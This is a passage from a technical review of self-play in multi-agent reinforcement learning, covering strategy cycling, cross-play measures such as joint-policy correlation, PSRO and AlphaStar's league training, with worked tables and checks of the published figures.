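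The evidence of cycling in the other board games is weaker still. In Connect Four, attackers' win rates against the naive agent fell from 90% to 82% over training, which Savcı counts as flat. In Hex they stayed at 93%, which Savcı attributes to the learner being unable to master the game. A flat curve can therefore mean cycling, slow learning or no learning. The curves also measure the same thing as the final results, so a moving reference can help less if attackers already struggle against the naive agent.

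Another explanation is that the pull slows learning, and Animal Shogi is small enough for an unrestrained learner to become good within 1,000 updates. Longer training would help separate the two explanations, because the other agents should catch up if the naive agent was only faster. Checkpoint matrices from naive self-play in all four games would be a more direct test. If Savcı's explanation is right, they should show cycles of wins and losses in Connect Four and Othello but not in Animal Shogi. The link between cycling and the benefit of a moving reference is well supported in the small exact games, but the evidence for it in the board games comes mainly from one exception, Animal Shogi.

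### Changing the game

An experimenter can test whether the game causes cycling by changing the game while keeping the learners the same. *Pick Your Battles* (Garnelo, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) does this with a continuous version of rock-paper-scissors. Each policy is a point on a plane with several winning regions that beat one another in a ring, and a policy can also be a stronger or weaker example of its type. One version of the game has three regions, and the other has seven that are closer together, which makes its cyclic part larger.

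More populations cycled in the seven-region version of the game than in the other version. The training methods were the same in both, so this is some of the most direct evidence that a game's structure affects cycling. Garnelo and colleagues also prove that in a game of pure skill, the gradients against all opponents point in the same direction, so the choice of opponent matters little there.

Their main experiment compared nine rules for which agents in a population train against which, with 15 populations of four agents trained under each rule. Agents that played only against past versions of themselves kept cycling in the three-region game. But because they moved independently, together they covered about as many winning regions as populations whose agents had settled. As in repeated rock-paper-scissors, a set of cycling agents can be more useful than any one of its members.

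### Which results carry over

The experiments changed different things, and few used the same test.

| Experiment | What changed | Runs per condition | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated rock-paper-scissors | Which past versions the learner met | 1 for each matrix | Checkpoints from the same run |
| Badminton | Mix of old, recent and hand-written opponents | 5 | Fixed pool of checkpoints |
| Board games with a moving reference | Reference policy and training opponent | 8 | Newly trained attackers |
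| Continuous rock-paper-scissors | Who trained with whom, and how cyclic the game was | 15 populations | Movement between strategies, and matches against other populations |

The best-replicated finding is that practice against a wide range of past versions helps an agent beat past versions. It appears in repeated rock-paper-scissors, badminton and the earlier robot experiments with a Hall of Fame. There is much less evidence that this practice protects against a new attacker. In Savcı's board games, fictitious self-play was harder to exploit than naive self-play only in Othello. Pools of separate checkpoints could still protect against new attackers, because they may offer more variety than the average opponent used in fictitious self-play. But the board-game result is a reason not to infer that protection from better results against past versions.

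Results from a small number of runs can also be misleading. Savcı reports that an early experiment, with two seeds and fewer settings, pointed to the opposite conclusion from the larger one about which moving reference was more robust. Small differences in the matrices from single runs of repeated rock-paper-scissors may be misleading for the same reason, though chance is unlikely to explain a pattern as regular as the one from naive self-play.

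Garnelo and colleagues ran a rare test of whether lessons from small games hold in a large one. They tried five of their training rules in StarCraft II, with four agents per population, one map and one of the game's three factions. They scored each population by its best agent's average win rate against a set of hand-coded strategies. Having every agent train against every other gave the highest score, 47%, and those agents built the widest range of units, although in continuous rock-paper-scissors the same rule had tended to push all agents towards the same strategy. Training in a one-way ring, which had kept agents varied in the small game, scored 30%. Simple self-play scored 44%, even though its agents had kept cycling in the small game.

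## What happens when independently trained agents meet

Cross-play, in which agents from separate training runs play each other, shows how an agent does against unfamiliar opponents. A tournament among checkpoints from one run can't show this, because they all descend from the same network. The cleanest version of cross-play uses runs that share the game, the algorithm and the amount of training, and differ only in their random seed. The seed starts the random number generator, so it determines the initial weights and every random choice during training. An opponent from such a run should on average be about as skilled as the agent's own training partner.

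### Joint-policy correlation

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced joint-policy correlation (JPC) to measure how much reward agents lose when they meet a stranger. They applied it first to independent learning, in which two networks train together and each treats the other as part of its surroundings. The test has four steps:

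1. Repeat the same training several times with different seeds. Each run produces one network for player 1 and one for player 2.
2. Pair every player 1 with every player 2 for 100 episodes.
3. Add the two players' rewards in each episode and enter the average total in a matrix, with a row for each player 1 and a column for each player 2.
4. Average the diagonal entries, where the two networks trained together, to get D. Average all the other entries to get O.

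The proportional loss is (D − O)/D.

The main test game was laser tag on a small grid. An agent sees 17 squares ahead, 10 to either side and 2 behind, and it can fire a beam of light. Hitting the other agent twice earns one point and sends the victim back to a starting position. An episode lasts 1,000 steps. These are the results from five runs on a map called small2:

| | Player 2, run 0 | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
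|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1, run 0 | **30.7** | 30.9 | 23.9 | 3.7 | 9.2 |
| Player 1, run 1 | 29.9 | **30.8** | 17.8 | 11.0 | 15.5 |
| Player 1, run 2 | 14.6 | 12.9 | **30.3** | 7.3 | 23.8 |
| Player 1, run 3 | 27.3 | 31.7 | 27.6 | **30.6** | 26.2 |
| Player 1, run 4 | 25.1 | 27.3 | 29.6 | 5.3 | **29.8** |

The five bold entries average 30.44 and the other twenty average 20.03, so the loss is (30.44 − 20.03)/30.44 = 34.2%. All five runs look equally successful on the diagonal, so a developer who saw only those totals would not suspect a problem.

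Much of the loss comes from one network, player 2 from run 3, which reaches a total of 30.6 with its own partner but between 3.7 and 11.0 with the other four. Its partner, player 1 from run 3, does well with everyone. Without player 2's column, the loss would be about 23%. Because one network can change the result this much when there are only five runs, 34.2% is a rough estimate of what another set of runs would show.

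Lanctot and colleagues repeated the test on two other laser tag maps and in two other games. In gathering, agents earn one point for each apple they collect, and the apples grow back. In pathfind, both agents get a point once each has reached its own destination.

| Game and map | Same run (D) | Different runs (O) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, small2 | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2% |
| Laser tag, small3 | 23.06 | 9.06 | 62.5% as printed, 60.7% from the means |
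| Laser tag, small4 | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7% |
| Gathering | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% |
| Pathfind | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2.2% |

For small3, the conference proceedings and the preprint both report a loss of 0.625, but the means printed beside it give (23.06 − 9.06)/23.06 = 0.607. At least one of the three numbers must be wrong, though the difference is too small to affect the conclusion.

In laser tag, the loss grew with the size of the map. Lanctot and colleagues attribute this to agents seeing a smaller part of larger maps, which is plausible, but three maps are little evidence of a trend. On small4, runs 0 and 2 had apparently learned compatible behaviour. Their two cross-pairings scored 18.2 and 18.5, while the other 18 cross-pairings averaged 4.3.

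### Lost coordination or lost matches

These results are hard to apply to competitive self-play, mainly because each entry is the sum of both players' rewards. Laser tag isn't zero-sum, because a tag gives one player a point without taking one from the other. Two agents can both score well if they meet often, or both score nothing if they wait in different corners. A low total may therefore mean that the agents failed to find each other, or even that one had become very good at dodging.

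Suppose two agents that trained together score 15 points each, and that in a cross-pairing one scores 20 and the other 2. The total falls 27%, from 30 to 22, although one player's score rises by a third and the other's falls by 87%. Lanctot and colleagues describe in an appendix a version of JPC that would show this difference by keeping a separate matrix for each player. Their laser tag results use the sum, so the 34.2% figure combines lost coordination and competitive weakness in unknown proportions.

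Lanctot and colleagues call their grid games coordination games. NIPS (2017) accepted the paper and published its reviews, in which one reviewer described the games as competitive and wanted to see collaborative ones as well.

The sum also makes the gathering result hard to interpret. If a pair collects nearly every apple that grows, one agent could take most of a stranger's share without changing the total, and so without changing the JPC. Lanctot and colleagues suggest instead that there was no loss because the game requires no coordination. In pathfind both agents always receive the same reward, so the 2.2% is better evidence of little loss, but only for cooperation.

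### Policy-space response oracles

To reduce the loss, Lanctot and colleagues replaced the single training partner with a mixture of partners. This was the original form of PSRO, and it has five steps:

1. Give each player one starting policy, which chooses its actions at random.
2. Play every combination of the players' policies and record the average results in a payoff table.
3. Compute a meta-strategy for each player from the table. This is a set of probabilities for choosing among that player's policies.
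4. For each player, train a new network by reinforcement learning. At the start of every episode, draw a frozen opponent according to the other player's meta-strategy.
5. Add the new networks to the players' sets, fill in the missing entries of the table, and return to step 3.

Suppose both players in rock-paper-scissors start with "always rock" and step 3 computes a Nash equilibrium. The best response to rock is paper, so paper joins the table. Paper beats rock, so the equilibrium of the new table is "always paper", and the best response to that is scissors. With all three throws in the table, the equilibrium is an even mixture, and no policy can gain against it. Lanctot and colleagues use this game as an example of the worst case, since the method has to find every strategy before it reaches the equilibrium.

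Several older methods are special cases of PSRO that differ only in the meta-strategy:

| Opponents that the new network meets | Method |
|---|---|
| The newest frozen policy only | Iterated best response |
| All frozen policies equally often | Fictitious play |
| An equilibrium mixture of the frozen policies | Double oracle |
| The opponent that is still training | Independent learning |

An equilibrium mixture may leave out weak policies, so a network trained only against that mixture never plays against them. Lanctot and colleagues therefore give every policy a probability of at least γ/(K + 1), where K + 1 is the number of policies in the player's set. With γ = 0.4 and ten policies, each one plays at least 4% of the games. Projected replicator dynamics, one of their methods for computing the mixture, raises a policy's probability when the policy does better than the current mixture and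 lowers it when the policy does worse, but never below this minimum.

*Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek, 2026) reduces the number of games PSRO needs by recording one set of games between the current mixtures and training every player's new network on it. The recorded games may contain too few of the moves a best response would make, so some versions of the method add exploration while recording.

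### Deep cognitive hierarchies

Deep cognitive hierarchies (DCH) approximate PSRO by training all the networks at the same time. The developer fixes the number of levels in advance and starts one learner for each player at each level, so two players with ten levels need 20 learners. Level 0 consists of random policies. Each learner trains against a mixture of the other player's policies up to its own level, and it regularly saves its weights to a shared disk and loads newer copies of the others. It adjusts its mixture using the results of sampled games, so it does not need a complete payoff table. DCH only approximates PSRO because the learners' copies of each other are always slightly out of date.

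With ten levels, the losses in laser tag fell sharply:

| Game and map | Same run | Different runs | Loss with DCH | Loss with independent learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, small2 | 28.20 | 26.63 | 5.5% | 34.2% |
| Laser tag, small3 | 27.00 | 23.45 | 8.2% as printed | 62.5% as printed |
| Laser tag, small4 | 18.72 | 15.90 | 15.0% | 71.7% |
| Gathering | 139.70 | 138.74 | 0.7% | 0.3% |
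| Pathfind | 90.15 | 91.49 | Below 0 | 2.2% |

The small3 row is also inconsistent, since its two DCH means give a loss of 13.1% instead of 8.2%. The improvement is large with either figure. Total scores between strangers also rose on all three maps (from 5.71 to 15.90 on small4, for example), so the smaller losses don't just come from worse play between partners.

The averages matter as well as the ratio. In Pathfind, DCH has no loss, so a developer who looked only at the loss would choose it over independent learners. But its agents average 91.49 with strangers, 14% less than the independent learners' 106.32.

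These agents drew a policy from their mixture when they played. Lanctot and colleagues also tested the highest-level policy alone, and its losses on the three maps were 14.7%, 27% and 11.8%. They conclude that the mixture matters during play as well as during training. The results on small2 and small3 support this, but on small4 the single policy had a smaller loss than the mixture. Most of the benefit on small4 came from the first few levels, since the loss had already fallen to 24.6% with three levels and 15.6% with five.

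### Interchangeable strategies in zero-sum games

In a cooperative game, agents from separate training runs can play well with their own partners but fail with each other. For example, if agents in one run learn to drive on the left and agents in another learn to drive on the right, a mixed pair will crash. Researchers often study this in Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and must agree on what hints mean. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) paired 30 cooperative agents in all 900 combinations, and pairs with more similar policies scored higher.

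This can't happen between equilibrium strategies in a two-player zero-sum game. Let u(x, y) be player 1's average result when player 1 uses strategy x and player 2 uses y, so that player 2's result is −u(x, y). Suppose one run ends at the equilibrium (x, y) and another at (x′, y′). Then

u(x, y) ≤ u(x, y′) ≤ u(x′, y′) ≤ u(x′, y) ≤ u(x, y).

Each step holds because no player can gain by leaving an equilibrium alone:

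- y is a best response to x, so switching to y′ can't lower player 1's result.
- x′ is a best response to y′, so player 1 can't do better against y′ with x.
- y′ is a best response to x′, so switching to y can't lower player 1's result.
- x is a best response to y, so player 1 can't do better against y with x′.

The chain starts and ends with the same number, so all four results are equal, and x and x′ each get exactly the value of the game against both y and y′. The first step also holds for any strategy in place of y′, so x guarantees at least the value against every opponent. Equilibrium strategies are therefore interchangeable, meaning that (x, y′) and (x′, y) are also equilibria.

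Cross-play in such a game therefore tests whether the agents have reached an equilibrium. If player 1 from one run scores 0.3 below the value against player 2 from another, then player 1's exploitability is at least 0.3. If player 1 scores above the value, player 2 is exploitable by at least the difference. In a symmetric game the value is zero, so any clear win proves that the loser is exploitable.

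The winner may be just as exploitable as the loser. "Always paper" beats "always rock" every time but always loses to scissors. Ties are also weak evidence that the agents are robust, because two runs that both end at "always rock" would tie every game. And a loss alone isn't enough to tell whether the loser overfitted to its training opponents or needs more training.

How often real runs should pass this test depends on the game. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, states that self-play provably converges to an equilibrium in zero-sum games with perfect information, where both players see everything, but can cycle in games such as poker, where some information is hidden. Such proofs don't guarantee that a large network will reach the equilibrium within its training budget.

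Interchangeability also fails outside two-player zero-sum games, which creates a problem for PSRO. Lanctot and colleagues point out that networks trained against one equilibrium of a general game may overfit to it. *Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers* (2021) extends PSRO by assigning probabilities to combinations of policies, one for each player, so that the players can coordinate their choices.

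### A cross-play measure for zero-sum games

The original JPC formula is useless in a zero-sum game because each entry adds the two players' scores, which always have the same total. With scores of +1 and −1, every entry is zero and the formula divides zero by zero. With scores of 1 and 0, every entry is 1 and the formula always gives a loss of 0%. For the same reason, *GameSmith* (2026), a paper on self-play across many generated games, defines its training objective separately for each side.

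Separate matrices for each player solve only part of the problem. Suppose each run produces one network that can play either side of a symmetric game. Network A's winnings against network B appear again as losses in the entry where B plays A, so the off-diagonal entries always average zero. If each run instead trains a separate network for each side, overfitting by player 1 lowers the cross-play average and overfitting by player 2 raises it, so the two effects can cancel.

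A better comparison is to have the final agent from each run play the halfway checkpoint from every run. If the final agents win 70% of games against halfway checkpoints from their own run and 55% against those from other runs, the 15-point gap suggests an advantage that works only against agents from the same run.

Differences in strength between the runs can also create a gap, because win rates level off near 0% and 100%. Suppose the final agent in each of two runs is 200 Elo points above its own halfway checkpoint, but the first run's agents are 1,000 points above the second run's. Each final agent wins about 76% of its games against its own checkpoint. Across the runs, the stronger run's final agent wins nearly every game and the weaker run's wins almost none, for an average of about 50%. The gap is about 26 points, even though the results depend only on skill.

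The experimenter can remove this effect by using the Elo formula to convert each win rate into a rating difference before averaging. Let r be a final agent's rating and s a halfway checkpoint's rating. If the Elo formula describes the results, each entry becomes r − s. Every run contributes equally to both averages, so the diagonal and off-diagonal entries both average to the mean of r minus the mean of s. The gap is then zero even if one run produced much better agents than another. The conversion fails for results of exactly 0% or 100%, which have no finite rating difference, so very uneven pairs need many games.

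For the zero-sum game in their paper, Lanctot and colleagues measured exploitability and results against fixed players instead of JPC. The game was Leduc poker, which has six cards and two betting rounds. Neural fictitious self-play, which trains a network to imitate the average of its past play, ended up less exploitable than DCH or PSRO, but DCH and PSRO won more from the fixed players. Lanctot and colleagues suggest that the DCH and PSRO agents were better at recognising and exploiting an opponent's mistakes. Good results against unfamiliar opponents therefore don't guarantee low exploitability.

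### Matches against strangers

In the wrestling and running games of Bansal and colleagues, agents could overfit to their training opponent and fail against opponents from a training run with a different random seed. This is the competitive version of the laser tag problem, although these games aren't strictly zero-sum either. In sumo, for example, both wrestlers lose 1,000 points if they draw.

*ToriLLE* (2018), which introduces a training environment based on a fighting game, reports a larger tournament. The 46 entrants were saved agents from three training runs, and every pair fought in both roles. Results between the runs seemed to reflect mostly differences in strength, with the first run's agents the weakest overall. Besides their seeds, the runs differed in whether training included a random opponent.

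The clearest overfitting in this experiment arose within self-play. A small difference between the two fighters' inputs made player 2 act differently from player 1 in a mirrored position. The agent then learned a strategy that worked only if its opponent made the same moves, which its copy did. Adding older versions and random opponents to training didn't fix this. The older versions may not have helped because they were still related to the agent. *ToriLLE* recommends training several separate learners against one another.

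*Territory Paint Wars* reports a similar failure, though from a single run. Two networks competed to claim squares on a 10×10 grid. After 8,000 episodes, one of them won 73.5% of its games against an opponent that moved at random. After 12,000 episodes, that figure had fallen to 21.6%, while its win rate against its training partner stayed near 50%. In another run, without rescaled inputs, the agent won 97% to 100% of recent games against its partner but only 12.6% against the random player.

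*Territory Paint Wars* describes the pair that won 21.6% as a Nash equilibrium between two specialists. The training reward includes half a point for each newly locked square as well as a reward for winning. Both players can earn these half points, so the training game is not zero-sum, and an equilibrium strategy could lose matches. If the reward were only for winning, an equilibrium strategy would at least break even against any opponent, including a random one, because the starting positions are symmetric. Some of what looks like overfitting may therefore come from the difference between the training reward and the match result.

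The proposed fix replaced the training partner with the random player in 20% of episodes. Across ten seeds, the agents' win rate against the random player then averaged 77.1%, with a standard deviation of 12.6 points. Because the agents had trained against the random player, this result shows that they learned to beat it, but testing for broader ability would require opponents they had not trained against.

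The same problem can arise when a developer selects agents from a cross-play matrix. *Automatically Reinforcing a Game AI* (2016) treats each random seed of a game-playing program as a separate player. A developer can play many seeds for player 1 against many seeds for player 2 and keep the best ones. But the winners may do well only against the opponents in the matrix, so the paper measures their performance against new seeds.

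### Held-out opponents in Melting Pot

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) describes Melting Pot, a suite of multi-agent tests. During training, the developer has unlimited access to the game but no access to the "background population", a set of agents that appears only in the tests. The test mixes the developer's agents with background agents and records the average reward of the developer's agents alone.

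This scoring would still work in a zero-sum game, because it excludes the opponents' rewards. The design also separates the effect of unfamiliar opponents from that of unfamiliar surroundings, since the agents trained on the same map with the same rules. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) uses the term "resident mode" for tests in which familiar agents outnumber unfamiliar ones.

A low score can have causes other than overfitting, such as background agents that are stronger than the training opponents or a situation that offers little reward to anyone. To measure overfitting, the developer would need to compare the score with how well an agent could do in that test if it had trained with the same background agents. The suite covers social situations in general, including cooperation, so an average over all its tests would be a poor measure of performance in zero-sum play.

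### Competitive Pokémon

*VGC-Bench* (Angliss, Cui and colleagues, 2025) reports full results for a two-player zero-sum game, the official competitive format of Pokémon. Each player brings a team of six creatures, picks four for the battle and has two on the field at a time. Both players choose their moves simultaneously. Angliss and colleagues estimate about 10^139 possible teams.

They trained two agents each with self-play, fictitious play and double oracle, one from scratch and one starting from a network trained to imitate human players. The agents played 100 games against each other agent and against each of several simpler programs. The table gives some of the results when every agent trained and played with the same single team. Each number is how many of the 100 games the player in that row won against the player in that column.

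| | Rule-based program | Self-play | Fictitious play | Double oracle | Fictitious play, human start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based program | – | 52 | 40 | 100 | 22 |
| Self-play | 48 | – | 30 | 95 | 61 |
| Fictitious play | 60 | 70 | – | 38 | 83 |
| Double oracle | 0 | 5 | 62 | – | 17 |
| Fictitious play, human start | 78 | 39 | 17 | 83 | – |

Fictitious play beats the version with a human start 83 to 17, that version beats double oracle 83 to 17, and double oracle beats fictitious play 62 to 38. Angliss and colleagues take these results as evidence that the game is cyclic. The last margin is the smallest, but if the two methods were evenly matched, double oracle would win 62 or more games only about 1% of the time.

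The agents' results depend heavily on the matchup, so their Elo ratings predict individual pairings poorly. Fictitious play is rated 1717 and double oracle 1573, which implies that fictitious play should win about 70% of their games, but it won 38%. The simple hand-written, rule-based program, rated 1621, should beat double oracle about 57% of the time. It won all 100 games, even though double oracle had trained against an equilibrium mixture of its own past policies.

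For fictitious play, Angliss and colleagues played the matches with the final response to the pool instead of a mixture of the policies in it, which may partly explain the result. As in the disc game, the newest policy can be easy to exploit even when the pool as a whole is not.

With three teams, the ring disappeared, and the six trained agents could be ranked so that each beat all those below it. Training with more teams may have made the agents less specialised. However, the test also averaged over more team matchups, so rings within particular matchups could have cancelled out.

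Training on more teams made agents weaker with a familiar team but stronger with unfamiliar ones. On the one team that all agents knew, the best agent trained on a single team beat the best one trained on 30 teams by 92 games to 8. With four teams that neither had trained on, the 30-team agent won 67 to 33. This is overfitting to the training teams, which is a separate problem from overfitting to an opponent's way of playing, but a match with an unfamiliar player and an unfamiliar team would involve both.

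Angliss and colleagues also found a case in which self-play agents lost on purpose. When the researchers prevented the two sides from using the same team, the agent could learn to lose deliberately with one team and win with the other. This doesn't worsen the network's overall results, because it plays both sides and each deliberate loss is a win for the other side.

These results compare training methods using one agent for each combination of method and number of teams, so some of the differences between methods may be differences between runs. They also don't show how two fictitious-play agents trained with different seeds would do against each other. With 100 games, the uncertainty in an even match is about 10 percentage points either way. *PokaiTrainer* (2026), which describes a newer agent for the same format, uses 256 games per comparison across 16 teams, for an uncertainty of about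 6 points, and 1,024 games for some close results.

*PokaiTrainer* has its agents always choose their most probable action in these tests, because the opponents are fixed and can't learn to exploit a predictable player. On the public ladder, where human opponents can adapt, the agent samples its actions according to their probabilities. Results against unfamiliar but fixed opponents are therefore little guide to how well an agent will play against one that learns.

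The strongest agent in the study by Angliss and colleagues won some matches against a player who had qualified for the Pokémon World Championships. Strong human players learned to beat it after enough games. When Angliss and colleagues trained a new network specifically against this agent, the new network won almost every game after 3 million training steps.

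## Evidence from StarCraft II and Dota 2

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, construct buildings and direct armies in real time, and each sees only the parts of the map near their own units. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) describes AlphaStar, the DeepMind system that in 2019 was rated above 99.8% of ranked human players with each of the game's three races (Terran, Protoss and Zerg). Many different armies can win and most of them have a counter, so an agent trained by self-play has many strategies it could cycle through or forget.

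AlphaStar's networks learned to imitate 971,000 recorded human games before starting reinforcement learning. They could therefore already play many styles when self-play began, and later training could preserve or erase those styles.

### Prioritised opponents

Fictitious self-play spends many games on old versions that the agent beats almost every time. AlphaStar instead used prioritised fictitious self-play (PFSP), which chooses opponents according to how often the agent beats them. If x(B) is the agent's win rate against opponent B, the chance of drawing B is

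f(x(B)) / Σ f(x(C)),

where the sum runs over all candidate opponents C. There are two versions of f. The default, (1 − x)^p, favours the hardest opponents, and a larger p favours them more strongly. The alternative, x(1 − x), favours opponents at about the agent's own level. AlphaStar used it for agents that were struggling, because an agent that loses nearly every game learns little.

Suppose the agent beats three opponents 95%, 50% and 10% of the time. With p = 2, the default gives them weights of 0.05² = 0.0025, 0.5² = 0.25 and 0.9² = 0.81. Dividing each weight by the total of 1.0625 gives that opponent's share of the games.

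| Rule | Opponent beaten 95% of the time | Beaten 50% | Beaten 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| (1 − x)² | 0.2% | 23.5% | 76.2% |
| x(1 − x) | 12% | 65% | 23% |

The difference matters most when a large pool contains one dangerous specialist. Suppose the agent beats 899 opponents 95% of the time and the specialist only 10% of the time. An even split gives the specialist one game in 900, while weighting by (1 − x)² gives it about 26% of the games.

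Both rules can leave forgetting uncorrected. The default gives no games to an opponent the agent always beats, so if the agent later forgets how to beat it, that opponent still gets no games until other matches reveal the drop. AlphaStar had separate machines that kept running matches between agents to update the win rates. The x(1 − x) rule also gives no games to an opponent that always wins, so an agent that has completely forgotten a reply gets no chance to relearn it.

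### Comparing four ways to choose opponents

Vinyals and colleagues tested these methods in a simplified setup where the agents played only Protoss against Protoss, on one map, for 10^10 steps. One of AlphaStar's learners processed about 50,000 steps per second, so 10^10 steps is a little over two days of training, compared with 44 days for the full system.

| Training opponents | Elo | Minimum win rate against past versions, averaged over time |
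|---|---|---|
| Half latest version, half PFSP | 1540 | 71% |
| Latest version only (naive self-play) | 1519 | 46% |
| PFSP only | 1273 | 70% |
| Fictitious self-play | 1143 | 69% |

Naive self-play was about as strong by Elo as the best method, whose 21-point lead predicts a win rate of only about 52% on Vinyals and colleagues' rating scale. But on average, at least one of its past versions beat it in more than half of their games. Replacing half of the games against the latest version with PFSP games removed this weakness with no visible loss of strength.

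Fictitious self-play, by contrast, preserved skills by training against old opponents. It did almost as well as the best method against its past versions but was nearly 400 points weaker. PFSP alone gained 130 points over it, and adding games against the latest version produced most of the improvement, another 267 points.

The minimum win rate is an imperfect measure of forgetting because it also depends on how fast the agent improves. An agent that has stopped improving will score about 50% against its newest checkpoint even if it has forgotten nothing. Slow progress probably doesn't explain the 46%, though, since the naive agent ended up almost as strong as the best one. As in repeated rock-paper-scissors, the mixed agent's better record suggests forgetting rather than forced cycling, although the two agents had different predecessors.

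Each method has one number, so the 21-point gap may be due to chance. The gap of 25 percentage points in the minimum is harder to attribute to chance.

The experiment may also understate how much forgetting naive self-play causes. All four methods started from the imitation network, and a penalty kept the agents close to it throughout training. In a separate comparison, adding this penalty raised the agent's Elo from 1020 to 1400, a larger gain than that from switching from fictitious self-play to PFSP. DeepMind's 2019 post *AlphaStar* describes the penalty as partly a protection against forgetting.

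### The league

PFSP can only choose among the opponents it has. To supply better ones, AlphaStar trained a "league" of agents with three different roles.

| Role | Opponents | When a frozen copy joins the league | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 35% current main agents, 50% PFSP over the whole league, 15% PFSP over forgotten opponents and past main exploiters | Every 2 billion steps | It continues training and never resets |
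| Main exploiter | The main agents only | After it beats all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | It resets to the imitation network |
| League exploiter | PFSP over the whole league | After it beats every player in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | It resets with a probability of 25% |

"Forgotten opponents" are past versions of the main agents that the current one can no longer beat. The system responds directly to forgetting by detecting these lost matchups and reserving games for them. If there are no forgotten opponents or strong exploiters, the 15% goes to self-play.

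Exploiters don't have to be good players overall. A main exploiter that wins with one odd trick is useful because its frozen copy stays in the league, where the main agents must learn to beat it. If its win rate against the main agents is below 20%, it practises against their older versions until it can compete. Each older version is chosen with a probability proportional to x(1 − x), where x is the exploiter's win rate against that version.

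Vinyals and colleagues also measured what each role added, in the same simplified setup.

| League | Elo of the main agents | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1693 | 35% |
| With league exploiters as well | 1824 | 62% |

Relative population performance is the expected result when two populations play each other, each using its best mixture of agents. For example, if one population has only "always rock" and "always paper" and the other has all three throws, the first population's best mixture is one third rock and two thirds paper. This scores 33% against the other population's best mixture, with ties counted as half a win.

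This measure covers the whole league, so a league scores higher if it has exploiters that its main agents could not replace. The rise from 6% to 62% therefore partly reflects a wider choice of strategies.

The Elo ratings are better evidence about the main agents, but the test favours the full league. The test opponents include 20 league exploiters from AlphaStar's full training run, and only the main agents in the last row had practised against agents with that role. Exploiters also need their own training, which took up nine of the twelve learners in the full system, and Zhang and colleagues note that the three roles significantly increase the computation required. The comparison doesn't measure how much of the gain a main agent would get if that computation went to ordinary training instead.

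### Cycles inside AlphaStar's league

DeepMind illustrates strategy cycling with three Protoss units. Stalkers usually shoot down Void Rays, Immortals usually beat Stalkers, and Void Rays usually beat Immortals, which cannot shoot at air units. An agent that trains only against its latest version could switch from Void Rays to Stalkers to Immortals, then back to Void Rays.

The post then describes something closer to forgetting. Some armies are easier to improve than others, so training concentrates on those. The agent stops practising with the other armies and gets worse results with them, which gives it even less reason to use them. This can happen to a good strategy even when the game has no cycle. The unit example is an illustration, and DeepMind doesn't present it as a record of a particular training run.

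The league's results contain direct evidence of cycles. Counting only win rates of at least 70%, Vinyals and colleagues found about 3 million cycles of three players that included at least one exploiter, and about 200 that included only main agents. These counts exaggerate the difference in frequency because the league contained far more exploiters. In *TStarBot-X*, a later StarCraft II project at Tencent, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) calculate that each main agent contributed about 86 of the roughly 900 players. That makes about 2.8 million possible trios of main agents and 118 million others. Cycles occurred in about 0.007% of the main-agent trios and 2.5% of the others, so they were still several hundred times rarer among main agents.

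Vinyals and colleagues also computed a Nash equilibrium over all the players that existed at each point in training, and it gave most of its weight to recent players. Player 40, for example, was part of the equilibrium from its creation on day 20 until newer agents completely dominated it five days later. If the main agents had been cycling, old players should have kept reappearing in the equilibrium as counters to the latest ones.

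This is good evidence that the league as a whole did not get worse against its own earlier players, but weaker evidence about the individual main agents, because the equilibrium can also include exploiters. Like the Hall of Fame robots, the main agents had also practised against the players in the test.

Vinyals and colleagues tested the main agents against agents from outside the league, trained separately to follow 17 human strategies. The main agents did better against these as training went on. (The figure's caption, read literally, reverses this result by describing a rising share of test agents that beat the main agents.) One of the strategies was a cannon rush, in which a player secretly builds defensive cannons next to the opponent's base at the start of the game. Yet Huang, Wu and colleagues, in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, report that in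 AlphaStar's published games against humans, Grandmaster players easily beat it with uncommon strategies such as a cannon rush. The agent trained to cannon rush was evidently a poor substitute for a person who had mastered the strategy. Huang and colleagues also point out that AlphaStar rarely scouted, so it often lacked information about what its opponent was doing.

The official rating could not have reliably revealed such a weakness, because AlphaStar played anonymously against changing opponents who had little opportunity to study it. Vinyals and colleagues state that games under these conditions do not directly measure how exploitable AlphaStar was under repeated play.

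### Rebuilding the league with less computation

Han and colleagues tried to reproduce AlphaStar's league for Zerg against Zerg. They found that PFSP was enough for an agent to keep beating its past versions, but not to discover robust or new strategies. A league with one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters had the same limitation. Within five days, nearly all its agents were building the same five unit types, and most other unit types had gradually disappeared.

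That looks like forgetting, since the agents started from human games that included the missing units. But an agent may also abandon a unit because better play no longer needs it. Han and colleagues found that in AlphaStar's published games, its Zerg agent also used only four unit types against other Zerg players. They suggest that exploration may be difficult in this matchup or that the best strategy may not require variety. Matches between the late agents and earlier ones that still used the missing units would help distinguish forgetting from a justified change.

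The solution was to start some exploiters from six networks, each trained on human games with a particular unit or strategy. Other exploiters continued from earlier exploiters instead of resetting to the imitation network, because a fresh exploiter could hardly catch up with the main agent in a short training period. With the same computing resources, the new league used a much wider range of units. After 33 days, its main agent won more than half of its games against almost every earlier player in the league.

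Exploiters also caused what Han and colleagues describe as overfitting. For a while, the strongest exploiter walled off its base and quickly built Mutalisks, which fly. The main agent responded by building anti-air defences whenever it saw a wall, even before it saw any flying units. This made sense against that exploiter but was wasteful against opponents who built walls for other reasons. Han and colleagues also warn that several strong exploiters with similar strategies can abruptly change what the main agent learns. PFSP makes this worse because it matches the main agent more often against opponents that are beating it.

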